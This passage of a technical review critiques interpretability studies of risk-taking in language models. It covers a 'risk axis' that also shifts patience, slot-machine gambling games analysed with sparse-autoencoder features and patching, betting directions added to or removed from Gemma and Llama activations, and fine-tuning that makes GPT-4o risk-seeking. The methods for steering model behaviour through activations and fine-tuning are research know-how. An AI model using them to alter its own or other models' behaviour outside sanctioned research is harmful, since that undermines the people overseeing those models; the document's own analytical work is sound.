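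Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" could hide damage to the model. If steering left only 0.3% on "A" and 0.1% on "B", the rescaled figures would be 75% and 25%, although the model would almost never give either answer. Format problems can be common under steering. When Walsh and Barkett steered at a strength of −50, 106 of 216 answers to one group of prompts did not contain exactly the two numbers requested. Gemma's free text remained fluent at a multiplier of 900, so the model was not badly damaged at the final layer. Reporting the total probability of "A" and "B" would show whether rescaling hid any damage on the gambles.

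### A risk axis that also shifts patience

In July 2025, Leng and Nguyen reported in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* that several language models have a "risk axis", a single direction whose values put the models' lottery choices in order. They found it by training a sparse linear probe on prompts that elicited risk-averse and risk-seeking answers. Small shifts along the axis changed the models' choices as expected.

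The same steering changed how the models chose between money now and more money later. Economists describe such choices with a discount rate, which measures how quickly the value of a payment falls with delay. Someone indifferent between $100 today and $110 in a year has a discount rate of 10%. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the models' discount rates, making them more patient, and steering towards risk aversion raised them. This is the reverse of the pattern in people, among whom greater patience tends to go with risk aversion. Steering along the axis had only a weak effect on dictator games, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share, and the effect varied by model.

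The evidence is hard to weigh because the abstract omits the models' names and the effect sizes. A later description of the work, Metrics and Models' *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2026), describes the axis as "approximately one-dimensional" and part of the decision mechanism. Steering alone cannot establish that the axis is part of the mechanism; that would require removing or patching it.

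Training one probe always produces one direction, so calling risk-taking "one-dimensional" has to mean that no other direction matters much. The results of Kocielnik and colleagues count against this in the four models they tested, because they show at least two largely separate ways to change risk-taking. Vectors from task instructions and vectors from the models' own choices both changed how the models played. When the researchers removed from each kind of vector everything it shared with the other, about 92% of the effects remained.

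The shared effect on patience makes it less certain that "risk" is the right name for the axis. The axis could still represent risk attitude, though, because the models may treat a delayed payment as uncertain. For example, if a model is offered $100 now or $150 in a year and assumes a 20% chance that the later payment never arrives, waiting is a gamble with an expected value of $120. A more risk-seeking model would be more willing to wait. If this explanation is right, telling the model that the later payment is guaranteed should make the effect much smaller.

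Alternatively, steering along the axis may push the model towards larger amounts. The risky option in a lottery usually has the largest prize, and the patient option is usually the larger payment, so a pull towards big numbers would make a model look both risk-seeking and patient. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues from their instruction-based vectors, they found that cues about quantity explained most of the loss. To test for this, researchers could offer the model a choice between a 50% chance of $100 and a gamble with a 25% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $50. Both have an expected value of $50 and a top prize of $100, but their standard deviations are $50 and about $35. A vector for risk attitude should change this choice, while a pull towards the largest number in the prompt should have little effect.

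Vectors that aren't built from choices about risk can also change a model's patience. Mráz and Shenk built a vector for Qwen3 32B from short-term and long-term answers to planning questions, then tested it on offers of money now or later. Without steering, the later payment had to be about 2.7 times the immediate one, on average, for the model to choose it. Steering towards the short term raised this figure to 8.3, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. They warn that the long-term answers were also more abstract and concerned with prevention, so the vector may not represent time alone.

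Using this patience vector to steer choices between gambles would complement Leng and Nguyen's experiment, in which a risk axis changed patience. If the patience vector changed those choices as much as the risk axis changed patience, both vectors might act on something more general, such as the appeal of a larger reward. If it had no effect on them, the models would have at least one way of adjusting patience that is separate from risk.

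## Slot-machine features identified by activation patching

Lee and colleagues made the strongest claim in this literature in the September 2025 version of their slot-machine paper, which reported that 441 features in Llama 3.1 8B control how much risk the model takes. They compared games that ended in bankruptcy with games the model chose to leave, then patched each group's average activations into other games. But the two groups differ in much besides risk, so the features could represent the balance, the prompt or the word "quit", and some may have qualified by chance. The researchers have since revised the paper and now base their causal claim on directions built from the size of the model's bets.

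### The game

The model starts with $100 and decides in each round whether to bet or quit. A bet wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, so the average result per dollar is:

0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10

A $10 bet loses $1 on average and a $100 bet loses $10, so a model that maximized expected value would quit before the first round.

The standard deviation of a bet's outcome is about 1.4 times the stake, so smaller bets reduce the spread of outcomes as well as the expected loss. A model that bets little might therefore be risk-averse or might just be limiting its expected loss, and the game can't distinguish between the two.

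In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose an amount from $5 to $100. The prompt always gave the odds, the current balance and the results of the last five rounds. After three losses in a row, it also included a warning. The researchers could add any combination of five further elements, which makes 32 versions:

- a goal of doubling the money to $200
- an instruction to maximise rewards
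- a hint that the machine may have a hidden pattern
- a reminder of the payout
- a reminder of the win rate, with the remark that the model will lose about 70% of the time

Before looking inside Llama, Lee and colleagues ran 3,200 games with each of four commercial models.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
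| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |

Part of the gap between the two betting rules comes from the bet sizes they allow. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and most of these games were much shorter. A player who is allowed to stake everything can go broke in the first round, and has a 70% chance of doing so if they bet it all.

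The researchers compare the models' play to human gambling addiction. They scored each game on an "irrationality index" and found that, across the 32 prompts, its correlation with bankruptcy was 0.77 to 0.93. But two of the index's three components measure how much of the balance the model stakes, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. The third is loss chasing, or raising the bet after a loss. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompts that produced more loss chasing led to fewer bankruptcies. Across the four models, bets rose more often after wins (14.5% to 22.0% of the time, depending on the length of the streak) than after losses (7% to 10%).

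The goal of doubling the money also increased bankruptcy, but this could be rational. Suppose a player must play until it has $200 or nothing. If it always bets just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything when that isn't enough, it succeeds about 45% of the time. With $10 bets, it succeeds only about 26% of the time. A model that follows the goal sensibly would therefore make large bets and go bankrupt in more than half of its games.

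### From 6,400 games to 441 features

Sparse autoencoders require access to a model's activations, so the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download. Their analysis had four steps.

1. Llama played 6,400 games under the same conditions. It went bankrupt in 211 of them and quit in the other 6,189.
2. The researchers recorded the sparse-autoencoder features at the final decision of each game, in layers 25 to 31. These are the last seven of the model's 32 layers. Each layer's dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 7,594 were active across all seven layers.
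3. They compared each feature's average activation in the two groups and kept 3,365 features that differed clearly.
4. They patched features with group averages and observed whether the model then stopped or went bankrupt more often.

The third step used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A feature had to have a d above 0.3 in either direction and pass a significance test at p < 0.001, corrected for the number of features tested. A d of 0.3 is a small difference. If activations were normally distributed, a randomly chosen bankrupt game would have a higher activation than a randomly chosen game from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative feature. Feature 16827 in layer 30 separated the groups best, with a d of 1.67, which corresponds to about 88%.

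The fourth step is group-average patching. Suppose a feature's activation averages 4 in the games Llama quit and 1 in those it lost, and is 0.5 in a new game. The researchers set it to 4, convert the features back into an ordinary activation, and let Llama continue. If Llama quits more often, the feature counts as "safe". A "risky" feature makes Llama more likely to continue or go bankrupt.

Lee and colleagues used this test to count 361 safe features and 80 risky ones, and concluded that "specific neural features directly control risk-taking behavior in LLMs". The table gives the published changes, which appear to be in percentage points.

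| Starting context | Features patched | Change in stopping | Change in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +29.6 | not given |
| Safe | Risky | −6.4 | not given |
| Risky | Safe | +28.4 | −14.2 |
| Risky | Risky | −7.8 | +11.7 |

The largest reduction in bankruptcy the researchers report is 14.2 percentage points. In their summary, they write that safe features reduce bankruptcy by 29.6%, but that figure is the increase in stopping in safe contexts.

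It is also unclear what one trial consisted of. A complete game ends in either stopping or bankruptcy, so a 28.4-point rise in the rate of one would mean an equal fall in the other. The published changes don't match, so a trial may have covered only one decision or a few rounds. If so, the experiment would show whether a patch makes the model quit sooner, but not whether it makes bankruptcy less likely over a whole game.

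### What else separates a bankrupt game from a stopped one

The 3,365 features that passed the comparison are 44% of all the active features in these layers, and they are unlikely to all represent risk. More likely, the two groups of games differ in many ways, and each difference has its own features.

The most important difference between the groups is the model's last decision, which is always to bet in games that end in bankruptcy and always to quit in games that end in a voluntary stop. The researchers recorded the activations at that decision, so any feature involved in producing the words "Bet" or "Quit" would separate the groups, whatever the reason for the decision.

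The bankrupt and stopped games probably also differ in their betting rule. In the four commercial models, only 50 of the 1,589 bankruptcies occurred in games with fixed $10 bets. If Llama's bankruptcies followed the same pattern, the model could choose its bet in about 97% of the bankrupt games, compared with about 48% of the stopped games. A feature that represents "I may choose the amount" would then separate the two groups well. The optional prompt elements cause the same problem, because those that encourage betting, such as the goal of doubling the money, would be more common among the bankrupt games.

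Bankrupt games also differ in the state of play. They end with a loss, often after earlier ones, so the balance at the final decision is likely to be lower and the history worse. The warning about three straight losses probably appears more often in these games, which changes the prompt's wording. The number of rounds may differ too.

Luck affects which group a game belongs to. Suppose Llama bets its whole $100 in each of two games. It loses the first, which goes in the bankrupt group. It wins $300 in the second and then quits, so that game goes in the stopped group, although the model took the same risk in both. The second game's final activations come from a point when Llama is ahead with $300, so they may have little to do with caution.

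Patching does not remove these confounds. Suppose a feature represents a healthy balance, and Llama tends to quit when it is ahead. Setting the feature to its average from stopped games could make Llama quit more often. The feature would then have a causal effect on stopping, but it would represent the balance, not risk. Features for the betting rule or the warning could have similar effects. A significant patching result therefore does not justify calling a feature "safe" or "risky", since these labels describe only which way the answer moved.

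The 211 games may also be a poor guide to how Llama goes bankrupt, because it rarely did so. It went bankrupt in 3.3% of its games, or 6.6% of those with free bets if every bankruptcy occurred there. In the revised study by Lee and colleagues, Llama went bankrupt in 72% of games with free bets.

### How many of the features could be chance

Lee and colleagues report 30 independent trials per condition. When the true probability of stopping is near one half, the standard error of a proportion measured in 30 trials is:

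√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09

Each proportion has a standard error of 9 percentage points. A patching effect is the difference between two such proportions, one with the patch and one without, so its standard error is about 13 points. At the usual 5% threshold, only a change of about 25 points or more would be statistically significant.

A test this noisy exaggerates the effects of the features that pass it. If thousands of features with no effect were screened, about 5% would pass by chance, with an average change of about 30 points, because the test filters out smaller changes. The published effects of the safe features on stopping, 29.6 and 28.4 points, are close to this. That may be a coincidence, but a real 30-point effect and this kind of selection would look the same in an average taken over the trials used to select the features.

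The risky features' average effects on stopping, −6.4 and −7.8 points, are too small to detect for a single feature with 30 trials, whatever the starting rate. Either the researchers pooled many features or trials for the test, or the features qualified because of a larger effect on something else, such as bankruptcy. The paper does not give the selection rule. If the researchers got the published effects by patching all 361 safe features at once, the estimates would be more precise, but they would apply to the whole set and not to any one feature.

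In the third step, the researchers corrected for multiple testing using a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. They report no such correction for the patching results, where it matters more because each test uses so little data. The number of features they patched is also uncertain. According to the text, the 441 came from the 3,365 features that separated the groups, but the caption to the published effects lists 1,366 features analysed. Testing each feature once at the 5% threshold would produce about 168 false positives among 3,365 features, or 68 among 1,366.

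Both numbers are well below 441, so false positives from a single test per feature would not explain the whole finding. But each feature may have had several chances to qualify, since the published results cover stopping in two contexts and bankruptcy in one. If a significant change in any of the three was enough, and the three were independent, about 14% of features with no effect would pass, or about 480 of 3,365, which is more than the paper found. Far fewer would pass by chance if features had to show consistent effects in both contexts.

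Chance should produce about as many risky features as safe ones, but the study found more than four times as many safe ones, which is a good reason to doubt that the result is purely random. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is cautious by default, but a flaw shared by all the tests could also have caused the imbalance. If the researchers compared every feature with the same 30 unpatched trials, and Llama happened to stop rarely in those trials, most patches would seem to increase stopping.

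The patching method could have a similar effect, because converting the features back into an activation can lose information the autoencoder missed. If that loss makes Llama quit more often, every patched feature will look somewhat safe. A control that passed the activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature would measure this effect. In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues report neither this control nor one with randomly chosen features.

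### Late layers and the word "quit"

Most of the safe features were in layers 29 to 31, the last three in the model. Risky features were more common in layers 25 to 28, but safe features outnumbered them in every layer. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a conservative bias in the model's architecture. They may have found a different pattern later, since a January 2026 summary of what appears to be an intermediate version lists 23 safe and 89 risky features, with the safe ones in earlier layers.

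A simpler explanation for strong effects in the last layers is that they are close to the output, where a patch can favour one answer word almost mechanically, just as late-layer steering can. If a patch raises a feature's activation by Δf, and the feature's direction is d, then:

change in [logit(Quit) − logit(Bet)] = Δf × d·(u_Quit − u_Bet)

Here u_Quit and u_Bet are the fixed output vectors for the two words. Suppose d·(u_Quit − u_Bet) is 0.1 and the patch raises the feature by 5. The score for "Quit" then rises by 0.5 relative to the score for "Bet", which would raise the probability of quitting from 50% to about 62%. This calculation doesn't use the balance, the odds or the model's attitude to risk. Apart from the final rescaling, the formula is exact for a patch after the last layer and approximate for the two layers before it.

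Calculating this product for all 441 features would require no further games. If the safe features mostly point towards "Quit" and the risky ones towards "Bet", the patching result would mainly reflect the features' direct effect on which word the model outputs. If a feature changes the decision but has a product near zero, it must act through later layers, which would make it a better candidate for representing something like risk.

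A feature's topic and the words it promotes can be closely related, as a public example shows. *Llama Scope* (2024) is a collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues do not name the autoencoders they used, but the number of features per layer matches one of the two sizes in this collection. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, lists a feature in layer 25 that a language model labelled "concepts related to gambling and risk-taking behavior". The words it promotes most include "playing", "winning", "slot" and "bet".

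This feature illustrates the problem, although the slot-machine paper does not name it. Its effect on the output suggests that it represents gambling as a subject, whereas an experimenter might expect from its label that it represents willingness to take risks. Strengthening it could make the model more likely to answer "bet" because that word is common in texts about gambling.

### A better patching test

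A better test would patch between two prompts that differ only in the risk of the bet. For example, one machine could pay three times the stake with a 30% chance, and the other six times the stake with a 15% chance. Both return an average of 90 cents per dollar bet, but the standard deviation is about $1.37 for the first machine and $2.14 for the second. Both prompts would have the same balance, betting rule and optional instructions, and the test would use the first round, when there is no history or warning.

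If Llama bets less on the second machine, the researchers could copy a feature's activation from the first run into the second and see whether the bet rises. A feature that represents the balance would have nearly the same activation in both runs, so copying it would change little. The activation of a feature that represents spread would differ between runs, and copying it should restore part of the larger bet if the model uses that feature. The researchers would need to repeat the test with lists of past payouts to rule out an effect of the printed odds.

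One way to study Llama's readiness to bet is to compare large bets with small ones, so that the answer is "Bet" in both groups, and to match different games on balance, round, recent results and prompt. The revised study uses a version of this comparison. Comparing runs of the same prompt in which Llama bet with runs in which it quit would not work if the model answers straight away, because its activations before the answer are the same in every run and random sampling determines which answer appears.

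The answer words need to vary as well. The prompt could ask for "1" or "2", with "1" meaning bet in half of the trials and quit in the other half. A feature that promotes caution should increase quitting under both meanings, while one that promotes a particular word should make that word more likely whether it means bet or quit.

Finally, the researchers should choose the features on one set of games and measure their effects on another. They could also compare the logits of the two answers instead of counting answers in 30 trials. This would eliminate the sampling noise for each prompt, and they could use the saved computation to test many more game states.

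## The revised slot-machine study: reading risk and setting the bet

The current version of the slot-machine paper by Lee and colleagues, accepted at NeurIPS 2026, compares two ways of finding a direction for risk in a model's activations. The first builds the direction from sparse-autoencoder features that predict how boldly the model bets. This direction predicted the bets but did not change them. The second subtracts the model's activations before cautious bets from those before bold ones. Adding this direction raised the bets of both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and removing it lowered them.

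The researchers now call the readout evidence correlational and do not claim circuit-level control. Their best-supported finding is about how much a model bets. It is less clear that the direction represents risk, because in another game the same direction made Gemma choose risky options less often.

### Changing the stake after a loss

Llama goes bankrupt far more often when it can choose its stake. In a new experiment, researchers identified which part of that freedom matters by comparing four betting rules, each with a starting balance of $100.

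| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Llama, once per game, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Llama, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Llama, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Llama went bankrupt much more often when it could revise its stake each round. It bet less at a time but kept playing, so it staked about $490 per game in total, compared with $68 under the fixed rule. Every dollar staked loses ten cents on average, so longer games tend to lose more money. The fixed rule also discourages playing on, because after losing $70, Llama has $30 left and must either stake all of it or quit.

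Bankruptcy therefore depends on a long series of decisions. For most of the new analysis, the researchers instead measured the bet ratio (the stake divided by the current balance) at each decision.

### Predicting the bet from activations

A probe could predict the bet ratio from the balance alone, because models bet differently when nearly broke. To prevent this, the researchers predicted each ratio from the balance and the round number, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and subtracted the prediction. They then chose the 200 sparse-autoencoder features in layer 22 that best tracked the remainder, and fitted a linear regression on those features with a penalty on large weights.

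They did all of this on four fifths of the games, tested the result on the rest, and rotated the split until every game had been in the test set. Keeping whole games together matters because rounds of the same game share a history. Fitting the random forest only on the training games matters too. One score for predicting whether Llama would raise its bet after a loss was 0.779 when the forest was fitted on all the data, but 0.293 when it was correctly fitted only on the training games.

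These scores are values of R², which compares the probe with always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of guessing the average)

The probe's R² for the slot-machine bet ratio was 0.167 on Gemma and 0.109 on Llama. These values correspond to correlations of about 0.41 and 0.33 between predicted and actual bets, but the probe's typical error is only slightly smaller than the error from guessing the average. If guessing the average missed by 10% of the balance, the probe would miss by about 9.1% on Gemma and 9.4% on Llama.

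A low R² can still reflect a real signal. The procedure removes the easiest part of the prediction, and some of the remaining variation comes from random sampling of the answer, which no probe could predict. When the environment fixed the stake, R² was close to zero, as expected. In related tests, the probe did much better than probes trained on shuffled labels, including on versions of the prompt not seen in training.

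It is less certain what the signal represents, because the prompt also lists the last five bets and their results. On Gemma, the game record alone gave an R² of 0.140, the features alone gave 0.167, and the two together gave 0.205. When the record was expanded to 65 quantities, the features added 0.044 to its R² on new games, but only 0.002 on game states absent from training, which was below the study's threshold of 0.017 for a meaningful addition. The full activations added 0.059 in both tests, so Gemma's internal state contains information about the next bet that the record lacks, but the 200 features capture little of it on new states.

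On Llama, R² was already 0.101 in layer 8 of 32. This would be unsurprising if the probe mostly picked up information copied from the prompt, such as the size of the previous bets.

R² also depends on the instructions. Among Gemma's decisions at mid-range balances, it was 0.191 when the prompt told the model to set itself a target and 0.044 when it did not. Lee and colleagues conclude that the freedom to set a goal improves the readout. However, in a separate test, this instruction also raised bets from 5% to 22% of the balance. If it also makes bets more variable, a probe has more variation to predict, and R² could rise without any change in how the model represents risk.

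### The same probe in three games

A general representation of risk should be useful outside the slot machine, so the researchers added two games with the same average loss of ten cents per dollar. In the mystery wheel, the model chooses whether to spin or stop. The wheel pays two, three or eight times the stake depending on the colour, and the basic prompt doesn't include the odds.

In the investment game, the model chooses between three gambles and taking its money back, which ends the game:

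| Option | Average result per dollar | Standard deviation per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 9 times the stake | −$0.10 | $2.70 |
| 25% chance of 3.6 times the stake | −$0.10 | $1.56 |
| 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake | −$0.10 | $0.90 |
| Money back, game over | $0 | $0 |

Unlike the slot machine, this game can measure a preference for spread, because its three gambles have different spreads but the same expected value.

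Separate probes predicted the bet ratio in each game. In the investment game, R² was 0.203 on Gemma and 0.268 on Llama. In the mystery wheel, it was about 0.07 on both models. The investment scores are not quite comparable with the others because they include decisions to take the money back, which made up about a third of Llama's decisions in that game.

Lee and colleagues found that the features that best predicted loss chasing in the slot machine did worse than a random baseline on the mystery wheel. Transfer in the other direction also failed. For the bet ratio, any two games shared 56–67% of their top 200 features on Gemma but only 5.5–14% on Llama. Both ranges are well above chance, but Llama's probes relied mostly on different features in each game.

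The researchers also trained probes to distinguish games that ended in bankruptcy from games the model quit. The probes' directions for different games were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means pointing the same way). Yet on Gemma, a probe trained on the slot machine ranked endings in the mystery wheel correctly 92% of the time.

These results are compatible. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream are always equal. One probe might use only the first, with weights (1, 0), and another only the second, with weights (0, 1). The weight vectors are perpendicular, but the probes make identical predictions. Perpendicular probe directions are therefore weak evidence that the model represents risk separately in each game.

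The researchers looked for an axis shared across the games by deriving one from two games and testing it on the third. In layer 22 of Gemma, the AUC was 0.80 for the slot machine, 0.74 for the investment game and 0.52 for the mystery wheel. But random axes reached 0.61 to 0.69, presumably because bankrupt games differ from the others in many ways besides risk. The shared axis was therefore moderately better than random in two games and worse in the third. It did better in layer 12, where it beat the random axes in all three games, but the researchers had searched several layers for the clearest result.

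Much of what the games share in Gemma may be information about the balance. After the researchers removed the part of each activation that the balance could predict, Gemma's shared axis scored 0.54 to 0.55, below the average random axis in every game. Llama's scored 0.66 to 0.67 and stayed above the random average, though by only 0.006 in the investment game.

### Adding and removing a betting direction

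Lee and colleagues then built a second kind of direction and changed the activations along it. The procedure had five steps.

1. Take slot-machine decisions in which the model chose its own stake and the prompt did not tell it to set a target.
2. Subtract the bet ratio that the balance and round number predict, as before.
3. Call the top quarter of the remaining values bold and the bottom quarter cautious. At each layer, average the activations before the bold bets and subtract the average before the cautious ones.
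4. Scale the difference to length 1 and add it in six consecutive layers, at every token of the prompt and of the answer. One dose is 3% of the typical length of an activation at that layer.
5. Run 200 decisions at each dose from −3 to +3, using the same game states and random seeds every time, and measure how the bet ratio changes.

The researchers built the direction without using any of the games in the test. For comparison, they also added random directions of the same size, the direction from the feature-based probe, and a direction that tracks the balance. In separate runs, they removed each of the three directions they had built.

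| Model | Direction | Effect when added, in standard deviations from random | Change in bet ratio when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Betting | +4.42 | −0.037 |
| Gemma | Readout | +0.76 | −0.003 (not significant) |
| Gemma | Balance | +0.65 | +0.046 |
| Llama | Betting | +3.97 | −0.052 |
| Llama | Readout | within the random range | −0.019 (not significant) |
| Llama | Balance | within the random range | −0.006 (not significant) |

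Each dose of the betting direction raised Gemma's average bet by 4.6% of its balance. Removing the direction cut the average bet by more than half on Gemma, from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%, and by a quarter on Llama, from 21.1% to 15.9%. The removal results are more important because removal adds nothing along the direction, so they are evidence that the models ordinarily use something along it when they bet.

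The evidence is stronger for Gemma. Its random range came from 20 directions, so an effect of 4.42 standard deviations is very unlikely to be chance. Llama's came from only five, too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If random effects follow a normal distribution, an effect at least as large as Llama's 3.97 standard deviations would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The Llama figure also applies only to the strongest dose. The researchers accepted a dose if at least half of Llama's replies contained a readable bet, but required 80% for Gemma. If only half the replies are readable, their average bet could differ from the average Llama would have produced had the dose not damaged its output.

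The researchers compared runs with a direction removed to unedited runs, but not to the range of effects from removing random directions. Results for the other two directions partly make up for this. Removing the readout direction changed little, and removing the balance direction from Gemma raised its bets, so removing a direction does not automatically lower bets. Most random directions would be a weak control anyway, because an activation usually has only a small component along them. A stricter control would remove directions that account for as much of the activation as the betting direction does.

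The push is also easy to underestimate because it accumulates in the residual stream across layers. At a dose of 3, each layer receives a push of 9% of a typical activation's length, so six pushes in the same direction would add up to about half that length. That is comparable to the deliberately large push in Mráz and Shenk's patience experiment.

Quitting counts as a bet of zero in the averages, so a lower bet ratio can mean smaller bets, more quitting or both. Measuring bet size and quitting separately would show which of them the direction affects.

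### Whether the readout direction had a fair test

The contrast between reading risk and setting the bet depends on the readout direction's failure, but the appendix gives reasons to doubt that the test was fair on Gemma. The researchers fitted the readout direction in layer 22 and copied it into layers 16 to 21, where it may not represent the same thing. But they took the betting direction from the same layers in which they added it.

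Llama provides the better comparison because the researchers refitted the readout at every layer they steered, and steering with it still had no clear effect. But Llama's sparse autoencoders may be a poor match for the model. If they came from Llama Scope, which Neuronpedia lists under the base model, they were not trained on the instruction-trained version that played the games.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues fitted a probe for the same target directly to the activations, without the sparse autoencoder, and added its direction in the same six layers. The average bet rose from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at +3. This test had no random range, but the slope was about 70% of the betting direction's slope on Gemma. Lee and colleagues conclude that the readout direction fails because of the sparse-feature fit.

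A direction fitted to predict bets can thus change them. This agrees with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose steering vectors were also the weights of a regression on activations. Only the direction built from 200 features failed. The autoencoder may miss the part of the activation that matters for betting, which would fit the finding that the full activations predicted bets on new states better than the features did. The regression may also give weight to features that accompany bold bets without causing them, such as features for the results of recent rounds.

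Steering with one feature at a time would help to distinguish these explanations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do this when they study misaligned models. They select the features whose activations differ most between two models, then steer with each to measure its effect. If only a few of the 200 betting features changed the bet, the combined direction may have failed because the other features diluted the effect of those few.

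### Choosing where to push

The researchers chose the six layers in each model where steering worked best. On Gemma, they scanned all 42 layers and chose layers 16 to 21. On Llama, they compared four windows of layers and chose layers 14 to 19, which gave the largest effect. They then measured the effect they reported for Llama on new trials, so chance results in the search did not inflate it.

Even in the new trials, the betting direction had an advantage, because the random directions and the readout direction were tested in the window that worked best for the betting direction. A fair comparison would search for the best window for each direction separately. Choosing the best of several windows is unlikely to explain the effect on Gemma, which is more than four standard deviations, but this explanation is harder to rule out for Llama.

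Earlier attempts to steer in layer 22 alone had failed. Steering with the readout direction did not change Gemma's bets at any of six doses, and neither did steering with a random direction or two other probe directions. The search for a better window began after these failures. The later success shows that steering in layers 16 to 21 can change the bet, but the failures at layer 22 do not rule out a betting direction there, because those attempts used different directions.

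### A direction for betting or for risk

Adding the slot-machine betting direction to Gemma in the investment game lowered the rate of risky choices. If the direction represented a taste for risk, it should have raised that rate.

The researchers had predicted this from the angles between directions. In the investment game, the direction for large stakes and the direction for risky choices had a cosine of −0.67, so they were largely opposed. This makes sense if a player who picks a safer gamble is willing to stake more on it. It also means that "risk-taking" covers at least two tendencies in Gemma, and strengthening one can weaken the other.

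This result came from a larger test in which the researchers added four directions in each of the three games. One direction came from slot-machine bets, one from risky choices in the investment game, one from decisions to spin the wheel, and one from what these three had in common. The researchers predicted the sign of each of the 12 effects in advance. They set two combinations aside as uncertain because the directions involved were nearly perpendicular. They required eight of the other ten predictions to be correct, but only seven were.

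| Direction added to Gemma | Slot-machine bet | Risky investment choices | Wheel spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine betting | +6.0 | −2.2 | +3.4 (uncertain prediction) |
| Risky investment choices | −2.9 | +3.3 | +0.26 (missed) |
| Wheel spinning | +4.2 (uncertain prediction) | +3.0 | +0.32 (missed) |
| Shared | −3.7 | +3.5 | −0.34 (missed) |

The numbers are again standard deviations from the random effects, but each random range came from only three directions. With so few, a result must be about five standard deviations away to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the slot-machine direction in its own game is that far away. The signs are more informative, because 11 of the 12 matched the predictions, but this count somewhat overstates the evidence because the combinations share directions and games.

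Three of the seven successful predictions were of decreases. For example, the shared direction increased risky investments but lowered slot-machine bets. The test therefore supports the claim that angles between directions predict their effects, at least in two games, but not the claim that a single direction makes Gemma take more risk everywhere.

All three misses were in the mystery wheel. Lee and colleagues point out that Gemma already spun it 82% of the time, which left little room for an increase. This is only a partial explanation, because negative doses could still have lowered the rate, and the slot-machine direction did have an effect there, while the wheel's own direction had almost none.

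The method worked less well on Llama. The slot-machine direction raised the bet in its own game, but the investment-game and wheel directions made Llama less bold in theirs, even though they were built from its bolder choices.

Most of these results fit a narrower interpretation, in which the betting direction may represent a larger number as the next stake, or the large stakes already listed in the prompt. The researchers matched bold and cautious decisions on balance and round number, but not on previous bets or recent results, which also help to predict the next bet. To test this interpretation, researchers could add the betting direction while the model chooses an amount that involves no gamble, such as how much to pay into a savings account. The amount should rise if the direction represents large numbers, but not if it is specific to gambling.

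### Patching between prompts

Telling Gemma to set itself a target raised its average bet from 5.1% to 21.6% of the balance and cut its rate of quitting from 64% to 6%. The researchers tried to reproduce this effect by patching, which meant copying the output of layer 22 from runs with the instruction into runs without it. They patched at the last token, at the part of the text that both prompts share, or at all positions. The average bets were then 6.8%, 7.9% and 8.1%, respectively, none of which differed significantly from the bet without the instruction.

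The last figure would be 18% of the gap, so a small effect is possible, and the comparison used only 50 trials per condition. The patch was also limited because the shorter prompt has no tokens for the missing instruction, and Gemma can still attend to unpatched activations in other layers as it writes its answer. The null result makes it unlikely that layer 22 alone carries the whole effect, but the instruction could still act through a direction spread over many layers.

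In another experiment, the instruction to set a target interacted with the betting direction. On Gemma, each dose raised the bet by 3.6% of the balance under the unchanged prompt, by 4.7% with that instruction and by 2.2% with an instruction to maximise rewards. On Llama, the difference between the two instructions was reversed and did not hold up under a stricter analysis. An interaction is weaker evidence than mediation would be, because an instruction could make Gemma more sensitive to the direction without acting through it. Removing the direction while the instruction is present would be more informative. If the average bet then fell from 21.6% most of the way to 5.1%, the instruction's effect would probably depend on the direction.

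The appendices report no new test of the 441 features from the first version. The researchers acknowledge that the way a game ends is "only a coarse probe of risk", so they now build the betting direction from individual rounds. The failed edits in layer 22 of Gemma do not refute the earlier patching results, because those came from layers 25 to 31 of Llama.

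## Risk-taking learned in fine-tuning as a single added vector

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can teach a language model to prefer risky options, and the model will then also describe itself as risk-seeking. In the Gemma models studied, most of this change amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations, so a single vector can be enough to make a model favor risk. Nobody appears to have tested whether the model uses the same direction to choose between gambles before fine-tuning.

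### From risky choices to risky self-descriptions

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions with a safer and a riskier option. One question offers a meme that is certain to get 100 likes and another that will get either 1,000 or none. The model had to answer with a single letter, and training always rewarded the riskier choice. The researchers trained another copy to pick the safer option. The questions didn't label either option as risky, and none asked the model about itself.

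Afterwards, the researchers asked the first model how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". Other questions ask whether the model prefers risk or safety, or ask it to rate its attitude from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). Such self-description is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws on a pattern in its training examples that no single example states.

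### How low-rank fine-tuning works

Most fine-tuning of open models uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large table of weights W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product it adds:

output = Wx + s·B(Ax)

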